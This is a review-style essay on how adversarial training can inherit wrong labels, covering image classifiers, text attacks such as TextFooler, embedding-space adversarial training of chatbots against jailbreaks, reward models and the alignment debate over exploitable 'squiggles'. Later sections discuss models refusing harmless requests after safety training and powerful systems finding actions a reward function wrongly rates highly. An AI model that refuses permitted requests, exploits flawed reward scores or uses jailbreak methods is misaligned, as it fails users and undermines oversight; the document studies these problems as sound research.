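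Suppose the network has its boundary at 0.6. An attack on the point 0.3 fails until it can move the point by 0.3, so the adaptive bound grows to about 0.3. The network then trains on inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 with the wrong label, A. If the boundary is instead at 0.4, the bound for 0.3 shrinks to about 0.1 and the bound for 0.9 grows to about 0.5, so the network trains on inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 with the wrong label, B. In both cases the bounds adapt to the network's existing boundary, so training does not push the boundary to move. A fixed bound of 0.15 would at least have pushed it from 0.4 to 0.45.

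Early stopping has a similar weakness. If a network still classifies a digit as a 3 after it has turned into a 5, the attack counts as unsuccessful, so it runs to the end and the image enters training as a 3. The method reduces wrong labels only where the network's classification already changes when people's does. Even there it doesn't remove them entirely, because the last image in the attack lies just past the network's boundary and still has the old label. Training on it pushes the boundary outwards a little, so the next attack has to go further. Zhang's group found that attacks needed more and more steps as training went on. They took this as a sign of growing robustness, which it mostly is, but a boundary drifting into another class would also make attacks take more steps.

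How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistake the network usually makes. On photographs, the robust networks of Gaziv's group were still more sensitive than people, so networks like them would tend to choose bounds that are too small, which would reduce robustness but produce few wrong labels. On MNIST, robust networks kept their answers after changes that made people read a digit differently, so the bounds would be too large, and training with them would reinforce these invariance errors. Such errors may also be more common on photographs than they appear, because Gaziv's search could not have found them.

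### Inherited labels as label noise

A label can be wrong even if most people would still choose it. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, define a picture's true label as a set of probabilities, one for each class. A perturbation can shift those probabilities long before it changes the most likely class, but the perturbed picture keeps the original's label. They count this mismatch as label noise.

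Their example starts with many identical images that everyone would call a cat. A perturbation makes them slightly ambiguous, lowering the true probability of "cat" to 90%. If annotators labelled 100 of these images according to the true probabilities, they would label about 90 as "cat" and 10 as something else. Adversarial training labels all 100 as cats, so by this count about 10% of the labels are wrong.

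In the example, "cat" is still the best answer for every image, so the 10% is not the share of images whose human label has changed. A network that always answers "cat" makes no invariance error, but it learns to be overconfident, giving "cat" a probability of 100% where 90% would be right. A dataset could have a lot of noise in this sense even if people would still accept nearly every inherited label.

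Dong's group also derived a lower limit on the noise. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q) × a − (ε²/4) × b

where q is the average true probability of the labels on the unperturbed images, and a and b depend on how sharply the true probabilities change from one image to another nearby. The first term grows with the bound and shrinks as the original images become clearer. At large bounds, the second term can make the limit negative, and then it gives no information.

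The theory was meant to explain robust overfitting, a common problem in which robust accuracy rises and then falls on test images while it keeps improving on training images. This happens much less in ordinary training. Dong and colleagues found that the problem weakened or vanished with small bounds and with clearer training images, as their formula predicts. They also adversarially perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, at 16/255, and found that a network trained on them in the ordinary way overfitted noticeably. A network trained on images with random noise of up to 80/255 did not, so large perturbations alone don't cause the problem. But an attack differs from random noise in many ways besides its effect on labels, and the researchers didn't ask people what the perturbed images showed.

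### Soft labels from a trained network

To correct the labels, Dong's group trained a network adversarially and then used its predictions as labels for a second one. They made the predictions less confident with a temperature T above 1, then mixed them with the original label, giving the predictions a weight of λ. If the first network's adjusted prediction for an attacked frog is 50% frog, 40% deer and 10% other classes, then λ = 0.8 gives a label of 60% frog, 32% deer and 8% other. Most of the weight taken from frog goes to deer, the class that the picture has begun to resemble. With the random labels of Cheng's group, the weight can't be directed to that class.

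Earlier work used fixed values of T and λ. Dong and colleagues chose the values that best predicted the labels of attacked images in a validation set. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training labels | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Clean, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 47.35% | 41.42% | 84.91% |
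| Soft, fixed T and λ | 48.76% | 46.33% | 85.49% |
| Soft, tuned T and λ | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.47% |

The tuned labels almost eliminated robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, they raised robust accuracy in the last epoch from 19.75% to 26.24%. But since nobody relabelled the attacked validation images, the tuning presumably compared predictions with the original images' labels too. It would then reward predictions that match the original label, even where the attack had changed what the image shows.

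Soft labels may also help for reasons other than correcting mistakes, since they generally discourage a network from memorising its training data. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a unified explanation of why they improve robustness and reduce overfitting. Some researchers use them for different purposes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), for instance, softens labels by different amounts for different classes to make robustness more even between them.

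*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests the role of labels directly by dividing the training images into those a network can learn to classify robustly and those it can't, then shuffling the labels of the second set. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy during training on the images with shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. Robust accuracy on test images fell in the same way as with the original labels. The paper concludes that these images cause overfitting whether or not their labels are correct.

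This counts against label noise as the whole explanation, because a large increase in wrong labels should have made the overfitting worse. However, the test only replaced inherited labels with worse ones. If the inherited labels on those images were already too inaccurate to be useful, shuffling them would have changed little. A better test would use labels that people chose for the perturbed images, but the paper doesn't report one.

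### Hard images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, also trace the problem to a minority of images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during training, and compared the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images with the 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and to fall quickly on test images. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. The effect grew with the perturbation bound and was slight in ordinary training.

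A small calculation shows why attacks affect hard images more. In a simple linear classifier, an image's influence on the weights is roughly 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This value is 0.27 for a hard image at distance 1 from the boundary and 0.02 for an easy one at distance 4. An attack that moves both images one unit towards the boundary raises the values to 0.50 and 0.05. The gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45, so training on attacked images emphasizes the hard one even more.

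Leaving out hard images improved robustness, but Lee and colleagues could not find a reliable cut-off for how many to remove. They therefore kept all the images and softened each image's label in proportion to how hard the image was. This is nearly the opposite of the rule used by Cheng's group, which softens labels most for images that withstand large attacks. If the aim is to correct labels that no longer fit, Lee's rule seems more sensible, since ambiguous images are likely to be both hard to learn and easy to turn into another class. But difficulty is an imperfect guide, because an unusual photograph of a frog can be hard for a network and still look like a frog to everyone, even after an attack.

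### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, the method of Addepalli's group, combines several of these ideas to make networks robust up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. It builds on TRADES with AWP, so its loss has one term for the correct label on the clean image and another for the difference between the prediction on the perturbed image and a target. For ResNet-18, training lasts 110 epochs:

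1. For the first quarter of training, the bound is 4/255. The target for each perturbed image is the network's prediction on the clean image.
2. The bound then rises steadily, reaching 12/255 after three quarters of training. The target stays the same, because the researchers regard perturbations up to this size as imperceptible.
3. In the last quarter, the bound rises from 12/255 to 16/255, and training alternates between two kinds of batch.
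4. In one kind, the attack pays a penalty for increasing the LPIPS distance from the original. This should keep the picture in its class, so the target is still the clean prediction. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1.
5. In the other kind, the attack has no penalty and may change the class. It first runs at a reference bound of at least 16/255, and the algorithm then trims the perturbation to the current bound. The target mixes the prediction on the clean image with the prediction on the more strongly perturbed one.

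The mixed target is

α × (prediction on the clean image) + (1 − α) × (prediction on the strongly perturbed image)

and α falls from 1 to 0.8 during the last quarter. Suppose the reference bound is 24/255 and the image is a frog. The network gives the clean image 90% frog, 4% deer and 6% other classes. At 24 levels, it gives 20% frog, 70% deer and 10% other. With α = 0.8, the target for the image at 16 levels is:

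- frog: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%
- deer: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 70% = 17.2%
- other: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%

The target assigns most of the probability to frog and some to deer. The correction is mild because α never falls below 0.8, so if the network is certain about the clean image, the target assigns at least 80% to the original class. If most people would call the perturbed picture a deer, the target is still wrong, although it assigns less probability to frog than the inherited label does.

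The mixed target also depends on the network's prediction changing when the image does. If the network still gave 85% frog at 24 levels, the target would be 89% frog, almost the same as the clean prediction, so an image on which the network makes an invariance error gets no useful correction. Addepalli and colleagues use the network's prediction at the larger bound as a stand-in for the human label because large attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures that resemble another class. This is most reasonable late in training, when the network is already fairly robust, and the method uses mixed targets only then.

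### Results, and a score that can mislead

Addepalli's group tested robustness at large bounds with Square, the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack, and RayS, a similar attack. These attacks' perturbations don't follow the shapes in the picture, so the researchers expected people to keep the original label. The attacks need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image, which makes them far too slow for training. The table compares the group's method with AWP, the strongest earlier method in their tests. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The group ran AutoAttack at a bound of 8/255, and Square and RayS at 16/255, except on SVHN, where the bounds were 4/255 and 12/255.

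| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Query attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| | Oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 62.73% | 29.59% | 14.96% |
| | Oracle-aligned | 65.73% | 30.35% | 17.15% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | AWP | 91.91% | 75.72% | 35.49% |
| | Oracle-aligned | 94.61% | 77.96% | 39.24% |
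| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | AWP | 82.73% | 57.40% | 42.52% |
| | Oracle-aligned | 82.98% | 59.31% | 48.01% |

The method improved robustness on every dataset with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and took about as long to train as AWP. Its gains over AWP were larger on high-contrast test images, which fits the idea that the extra robustness is mainly against perturbations that preserve the label. This result doesn't prove the idea, because the link between contrast and human labels is untested.

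The improvement over AWP comes from the whole method, including the rising bound. The ablation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 isolates the two corrections, the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target. Here "gradient attack" means GAMA.

| Version | Clean | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 80.24% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| No mixed target | 79.29% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
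| No LPIPS penalty | 78.47% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Neither | 77.16% | 24.93% | 32.01% |

Without the two corrections, the network scores 2.2 points higher against the gradient attack, but its clean accuracy is 3.1 points lower. The robustness score counts "frog" as correct even when an attack has turned the frog into something people call a deer, so a higher score can mean that a network has learned to ignore changes that should alter its answer.

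The 2.2-point difference is 220 of the 10,000 test images. At half this bound, Bartoldson's raters found about 284 deceptive images among the attacked test images. Those attacks targeted a much more robust network, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but label-changing images could plausibly account for the entire difference.

The results against Square suggest that the 2.2-point difference doesn't all reflect better agreement with people. If Square's images keep their human labels, a network should give the original answer on all of them, and a correction that only made it notice real changes of class would not lower its score. Yet the corrected network scored 0.85 points lower than the uncorrected one. Repeated runs of the corrected version varied by only about 0.14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The corrections therefore seem to reduce real robustness slightly, probably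 because they weaken the training attacks. If the weaker training affected both scores equally, roughly 1.4 of the 2.2 points could reflect better agreement with people. Asking people to label the images on which the two networks disagree would show how much of the difference is an improvement.

### What human labels would cost

None of these methods used human labels for perturbed images during training. Addepalli and colleagues wrote that such labels would be expensive and that nobody could supply them while a network trains. They gave no figure, but the study by Reznik's group allows a rough estimate of about two cents per answer and ten answers a minute.

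A CIFAR-10 run with 49,000 training images and 110 epochs produces about 5.4 million perturbed images. Collecting one human label per image would cost about $106,000, and collecting ten would cost more than $1 million. Timing is a bigger obstacle than money, because the run takes just over seven hours on one graphics processor. Even with one label per image, about 1,200 people would have to label continuously to keep up. Each label would also be used only once, because the next epoch creates a new perturbation.

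Labeling only the images most likely to change class would help. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training uses mixed targets for half the batches in the last quarter of training, or about 670,000 images. One answer per image would cost about $13,000, but training would still have to wait for the answers.

People could instead set each image's bound before training starts. Collecting ten answers at each of four perturbation sizes for all 49,000 images would cost about $39,000, and the bounds could be reused in many training runs. The bounds would not be fully reliable, because the pictures shown to people would come from attacks on one network, and attacks on another might change the class at a smaller distance.

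The cheapest option is to tune the existing methods with human answers. Dong's method has two settings, T and λ, and the mixed target has one, α. Ten human answers for each of a few thousand attacked images would be enough to choose the values that bring the soft labels closest to what people see. For 3,000 images, this would cost about $600. Tuning would correct labels that are too confident on average, but because the same settings apply to every image, it could not fix the labels of individual images where the network misses a change that people notice.

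## Text, language models and learned judgments of what is good

A small enough bound on pixel changes always preserves the label a person would give a photograph. Text has no such bound, because even the smallest possible edit, changing one character or word, can reverse its meaning.

### One changed word

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example with two questions from the website Quora. The task is to decide whether the questions are duplicates. One is "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the other is "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" BERT, a 2018 language model that they had fine-tuned for the task, correctly answered "duplicate" with 92.2% confidence. They then made two separate edits to the first question:

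- Replacing "digital" with "digitized" hardly changes the meaning, but BERT switched to "not duplicate" with 92.3% confidence. This is a sensitivity error.
- Replacing "difference" with "sameness" reverses the question, but BERT still answered "duplicate", now with 97.6% confidence. This is an invariance error.

Each edit replaces one word out of eight, so both have an edit distance of 1, counted in words. Any bound on edit distance therefore allows both edits or neither, and training with such a bound can't teach the model to ignore the first edit without also teaching it to ignore the second.

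Many attacks on text therefore limit the distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close together.

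Another weakness of whole-sentence embeddings is that replacing one word may change them little, especially in a long text. Suppose a program represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, which all have equal length and are orthogonal for different words. Replacing one of n different words with an unrelated one then leaves a cosine similarity of (n − 1)/n between the two versions. That is 0.875 for the eight-word question and 0.98 for a 50-word film review. Modern sentence encoders do more than average word vectors, but one word can still determine whether a long review is favourable.

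Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example from TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for their neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to push opposites apart. Each swap needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence. The attack succeeded by the usual measure, although BERT had arguably responded to a real change in meaning. Adversarial training would still label the new sentence "negative".

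### Whether readers still see the same meaning

To find out how common such cases are, Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Both averages were well below 4, which corresponds to "agree".

The group then built a stricter version of TextFooler. Based on people's ratings, they raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole passages, and they added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4 on all three sets of reviews. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. Much of BERT's apparent weakness was therefore due to the earlier, looser limits, although the stricter limits probably excluded some harmless changes too.

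An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. For example, a review can lose some of its sense and still be clearly negative. Morris and colleagues point out that an edit can also keep the meaning but change the label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" and the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 participants read reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine attacks, and marked each as positive or negative. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

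| Attack | How it looks for changes | Original label |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model fills a gap | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Language model fills a gap | 55.4% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | Language model fills a gap | 71.1% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% |
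| None (unaltered reviews) | | 88.8% |

Across all nine attacks, people rejected the original label 28% of the time, compared with 11% for unaltered reviews. The rate was high for the three attacks that use a language model to fill a gap, probably because "superb" and "dreadful" both fit naturally into "the acting was ___". TextFooler's rate was almost as low as the rate for unaltered reviews, so most of the meaning that TextFooler loses must be irrelevant to whether a review is positive.

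Participants could not answer "cannot tell", so the 28% could reflect reviews whose meaning the attacks reversed, reviews so garbled that people guessed, or both. The attacks must have reversed about 22% of the reviews if they only reversed meanings, or garbled about 44% if they only garbled text. Both probably happened, since people also rated the altered reviews as less clear (2.60 against 3.44 out of 4). The study used only attacks that had changed the model's answer, so it could not find texts where people changed their answer and the model did not.

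The number of altered words had no measurable effect on how often people kept the original label. Within the range studied, a trainer therefore can't expect fewer wrong labels from limiting the number of changed words.

Morris and colleagues also used both versions of TextFooler to attack the 9,595 training sentences in a set of film reviews. For each version, they added the successful attacks to the training data with the original labels and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The loose version slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered test reviews, while the strict version slightly raised it. This fits the idea that wrong labels do harm, but the loose version also added nine times as many sentences (7,382 against 825), many of them ungrammatical. Neither version made BERT measurably more robust.

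### Balanced Adversarial Training

An advantage of text over photographs for studying invariance errors is that a dictionary can supply the label-changing examples. Chen and colleagues replaced a single word with its antonym and counted how often a model kept its answer. They used tasks in which the model compares two sentences, such as natural language inference, where it decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They chose these tasks because such a swap in one sentence usually breaks the relation between the two.

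They compared two existing methods of training against synonym swaps. A2T searches for swaps that fool the current model, much as PGD does for images. SAFER replaces words at random with supposed synonyms, without checking whether the model is fooled. The table gives the success rates of attacks on BERT. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

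| Training | Inference: synonyms | Inference: antonyms | Questions: synonyms | Questions: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER reduced sensitivity errors the most and increased invariance errors by 5 or 6 points. On RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the increases were 11 and 6 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that training against one error makes a model more prone to the other, but their A2T results don't support this. With A2T, antonym errors changed by no more than 2 points in three of the four comparisons and fell by nearly 9 in the fourth. A2T is closer to standard adversarial training than SAFER is, so the trade-off may appear only when training makes a model very insensitive to synonyms,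 or only with methods like SAFER.

Wrong labels could explain SAFER's result. The group took its synonyms from neighbours in an embedding space and acknowledges that swapping in such a synonym can change the meaning, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind". If the synonym sets also contained words that reversed the label, SAFER trained the model directly on invariance errors. But the model may also have learned from correct labels to pay less attention to single words in general. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST results at small bounds raised the same possibility, and nobody checked the training labels in either case.

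Nobody checked the test labels either. Chen and colleagues assumed that replacing a word with its antonym changes the right answer, but they give a counterexample in their own paper. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies an outdoor activity, and it still does if "great" is changed to "bad". Some of the answers recorded as antonym errors are therefore correct.

Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses contrastive learning, which moves a model's representations of some inputs together and of others apart. For each training text x, the algorithm makes one version s with synonyms and one version a with an antonym. The triplet version of the method adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss:

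max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

Here d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and m is a margin, which the group set to 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty is 0.8. Reducing the first distance to 0.05 and increasing the second to 0.9 lowers the penalty to 0.15. The algorithm does not require the antonym version's new label, only that it differs from the old one.

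Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same. Compared with ordinary training, antonym errors fell by about 40% on inference and 64% on question pairs, but synonym errors were two to three times as frequent as with SAFER. The antonyms used in training and testing came from the same dictionary, so the improvement may not extend to other ways of reversing a sentence's meaning. In a separate test where the group added or removed "not", SAFER increased errors on question pairs but had no clear effect on inference. The group did not report how Balanced Adversarial Training handles negation.

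### Perturbing the vectors inside a language model

For chatbots, adversarial training usually targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. R2D2, an early method, used a slow search for strings of text that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead, which reduced the compute needed for the whole training by a factor of 299.

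A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. In one method, an attack moves every token's embedding to make a particular harmful answer more likely, within an L2 bound of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. Training then lowers the probability of that harmful answer and raises the probability of a safe one, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The model also trains on a second dataset of ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the activations in the model's hidden layers.

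The inherited label here is the refusal, and people cannot check it. Unlike a perturbed photograph, a perturbed embedding generally matches no token, so there is no text to show them. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token would nearly always restore the original harmful request. Two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 1.4 lengths apart, so a move of 0.05 to 0.1 lengths covers only 4% to 7% of the distance between them. People reading the restored text could not tell how the model interprets the perturbed vectors, which it may treat as a different request, even a harmless one. Prompting the model to describe the request would use the system under training to check its own labels. Hidden activations are harder still to check, because there may be no text that produces them.

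The part of the training objective that lowers the probability of instructions for a weapon is right whatever the perturbed vectors mean, but the part that trains the model to refuse is right only if the vectors still amount to a harmful request. If the perturbation had turned the request into "tell me a story", the model should tell one rather than refuse. Such cases are probably uncommon because the attack aims at one specific harmful answer, but no one can count them.

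Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a simplified language model that predicts a number from a list of examples. They proved an upper limit on its error under attack, and that limit falls when training uses a larger bound on changes to the embeddings. In their setting the right answer stays the same however far the embeddings move, so a larger bound can't create wrong labels. The proof explains why continuous adversarial training works against jailbreaks, but it can't show when a bound is too large.

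### Refusals of harmless requests

If adversarial training teaches models to refuse wrongly, they should start refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 often refused such requests. Earlier tests had missed this because they measured safety with the usual chat formatting and usefulness without it. Models trained on perturbed embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests.

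The comparison is evidence against wrong labels being the main cause. R2D2 trains on readable text in which the full harmful request still appears before the added string, so "refuse" is nearly always the right label. The embedding method trains on vectors that nobody can label, yet it caused fewer needless refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute R2D2's problem to overfitting, including to the grammar of the harmful requests. If most harmful examples are blunt commands, a model can learn to refuse blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues tested for this with 40 harmless requests in the same style, such as "Tell me a story". Another cause is that a model can easily be safe by refusing everything, so these methods need ordinary conversations or some other pressure to keep the model answering.

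No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of adversarial training on refusals of harmless requests. Recent work shows that such refusals have many other causes. *XSTest*, a common test, contains 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that the prompts may have become too easy for the best models. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an undefended model refused 12.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. Self-Reminder, a defence that uses the prompt to remind the model to behave responsibly, raised this by 8.3 percentage points without retraining the model. Another defence, RPO, raised it by 16.1 points. Both kept refusals below 1% on ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, so those tests don't detect the problem.

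*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. It attributes the differences partly to training data, instruction tuning and choices in safety training. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The models also differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show what adversarial training would do to any one of them.

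An experiment could separate these causes by training copies of one model on the same harmful requests and ordinary conversations, giving each copy a different bound on embedding perturbations, starting at zero. Refusals at a bound of zero can't come from perturbed inputs. If refusals of harmless requests rose with the bound, possible causes would include wrong labels and a general loss of sensitivity to the content of requests.

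### Reward models

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model scores answers A and B as r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Adversarial training could make these scores harder to manipulate, but it could also train the reward model on wrong labels. Suppose people prefer an answer that says "take one tablet every eight hours" to a vaguer one. An attack changes "one" to "ten", which is a small edit and may also be a small change in embedding distance. If the altered answer is still labeled as the preferred one, the reward model learns to ignore the dose. This is an inference from the results on text classifiers. No published study seems to include human comparisons of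 the perturbed answers used to train a reward model.

Developers can avoid inherited labels by collecting new comparisons as training goes on. The language model then acts as the adversary, because training pushes it toward answers that score well, and people judge the answers it produces. The reward model only has to be right about text that the language model is currently likely to write. How many comparisons this takes depends on how widely each correction generalises. People may be able to keep up if one correction about doses also fixes the scores of similar answers, but not if it fixes only that answer. New comparisons also help only if the people making them notice that ten tablets is too many.

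### Whether adversarial training can remove odd errors

The reward model is a small example of a larger worry about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis describes a function that correctly rates how good ordinary actions look. If a powerful system used that function to search through unusual actions, it might find one that the function wrongly rates highly. Davis therefore thinks disputes about the future of AI may depend on the question of robustness, and quotes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

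Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a model learns, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but break the intended labelling. He thought no realistic increase in computing power would remove them. He also doubted that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

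Christiano thought that classifying every perturbation of a natural image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Results on photographs increasingly fit Christiano's guess. Larger models and more data have helped raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably, and the remaining errors include images that people also misread. But these results concern small changes to low-resolution images, while Yudkowsky's claim is about an intelligent search against a system with human-like abilities, so image classifiers are only an analogy.

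Christiano's guess also depends on the labels being correct. A larger model can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, so more capacity doesn't correct a boundary that inherited labels have misplaced.

Davis, who claims no expertise, was cautiously optimistic that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove the squiggles. Davis saw a clue in the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust image models also change people's answers. However, their search could not have found changes that affect people but not the model, so the model's boundaries may still differ from people's.

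Fort, who developed an image defence that does not rely on adversarial training, is more pessimistic about the standard method. He describes it as removing errors one by one, by finding misclassified images and adding them to the training data with the label people would give. He thinks there are too many possible images for this to succeed, and compares the method to chatbot guardrails, which users keep getting around.

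The evidence fits only part of this description. Adversarially trained classifiers resist attacks on photographs that were not in their training data. Language models trained by Xhonneux and colleagues became much more resistant to text jailbreaks, although training had perturbed only their embeddings. These models therefore learned more than a list of errors. But the resistance often doesn't extend to other kinds of change. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, L∞ training gave little protection against warped images. Fort's account also assumes that each added image has the right label, and training on an image that inherits a wrong label adds an error.

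### Labelling how good a situation is

A commenter on Davis's essay, apparently Wei Dai, questioned whether adversarial training could apply to human values at all. The method needs a list of the changes an adversary may make. If the adversary is a superintelligent system free to rearrange the world, the list would have to include almost everything. The method also needs correct labels, and the commenter argued that a label for "how good some situation is" can't be copied from a nearby example.

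The results on text support this last point. If one word can change whether two questions mean the same thing, one detail can change whether a plan is good. For example, two medical trials might be identical except that the patients in one never gave consent. A larger difference, such as moving the trial to another city, may hardly matter. For photographs, a trainer can limit training to changes too small to see, but descriptions of situations have no obvious equivalent. However, the studies of text tested sentiment and sentence meaning, so extending their results to moral judgment relies on an analogy, though a close one.

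Other commenters discussed whether real categories have smooth boundaries. One argued that a tiny change to a business plan can completely change its outcome, so a fully robust classifier of profitable plans may be impossible. Another answered that a model can learn a boundary that isn't smooth. Both may be right, but giving an input the label of a nearby example does require some smoothness.

The commenter considered asking people for new labels instead, but objected that this would be slow and expensive unless the system learned from few examples. As a rough estimate, if judging a situation took five minutes at $12 an hour, each judgment would cost $1, compared with about two cents for labelling a photograph. At that rate, one judgment for each of the 5.4 million perturbed inputs in a typical CIFAR-10 training run would cost $5.4 million in total. A large AI company could afford that, but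 not if it also collected several careful opinions on each case and repeated the process for every new model.

The last objection is that people might be fooled too. The commenter cited Gaziv's results, but the people in that experiment saw photographs only briefly. The results don't show that an adversary could mislead people who have time to think, discuss and look things up. An adversary could plausibly mislead such people about values, but the experiment supports this only by analogy.

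Errors of this kind would also be harder to recognise. For a photograph, the human label is the standard, so if everyone who looks carefully sees a dog, "dog" is the right label. But many people think a judgment about what is good can be mistaken even when everyone agrees on it. On that view, new human labels could still be wrong, and no survey would reveal it. The commenter suggested going beyond adversarial training and first solving "metaphilosophy", the question of how to reason correctly about philosophical problems, including what people should value. Nobody has yet turned this research aim into a training method.
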